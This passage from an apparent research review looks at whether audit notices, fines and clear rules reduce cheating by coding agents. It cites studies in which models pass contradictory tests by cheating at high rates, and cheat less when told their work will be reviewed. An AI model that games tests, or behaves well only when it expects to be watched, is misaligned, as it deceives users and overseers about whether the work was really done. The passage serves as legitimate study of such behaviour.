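The experiment can't separate the effect of an audit's likelihood from the effect of the fine's size, because the two always rose together and the models were never given a numerical probability. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary them separately. A new experiment could use the same purchase and keep the expected fine at $4,800, with a fine of $6,000 at a probability of 80%, $24,000 at 20%, or $240,000 at 2%. A model that maximises the company's average payoff should comply in all three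 cases. Repeating the test with the same fines, but with a list of past purchases instead of stated probabilities, would show whether rare fines lose their effect when a model has to infer the risk.

### Notices of review without a penalty

In other experiments, researchers tell a coding agent that someone will review its work but mention no fine. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave agents 20 small programming tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification, so an agent could pass every test only by cheating. In half the episodes, they told the agent in the prompt that a human auditor would review every file change.

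The notice reduced cheating slightly overall, but the effect was not statistically significant after Ozer and Nti corrected for testing several hypotheses. Their exploratory results suggest that the effect differs between models. The notice cut cheating by GPT-5.6 from 97% to 75% of episodes and by Kimi K3 from 95% to 43%, but hardly changed it for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus.

A clear instruction reduced cheating more than the promise of an audit did. When Ozer and Nti told the agent that the specification took priority over a contradictory test, and that it should leave that test failing and report the conflict, none of the seven models cheated in 280 episodes. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) found a similar pattern for Claude Sonnet 5.5 on impossible tasks. Notices of review or recording reduced cheating from 22 of 60 to between 6 and 8, while a plain rule against cheating reduced it to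 one case.

A notice of review may therefore work partly by reminding a model what the user wants, not only by making it expect to get caught. To test this, researchers could state the rule clearly in every prompt and vary only the share of tasks that someone will review. If a 1% review rate reduced cheating as much as a 100% rate, the reminder would be the better explanation.
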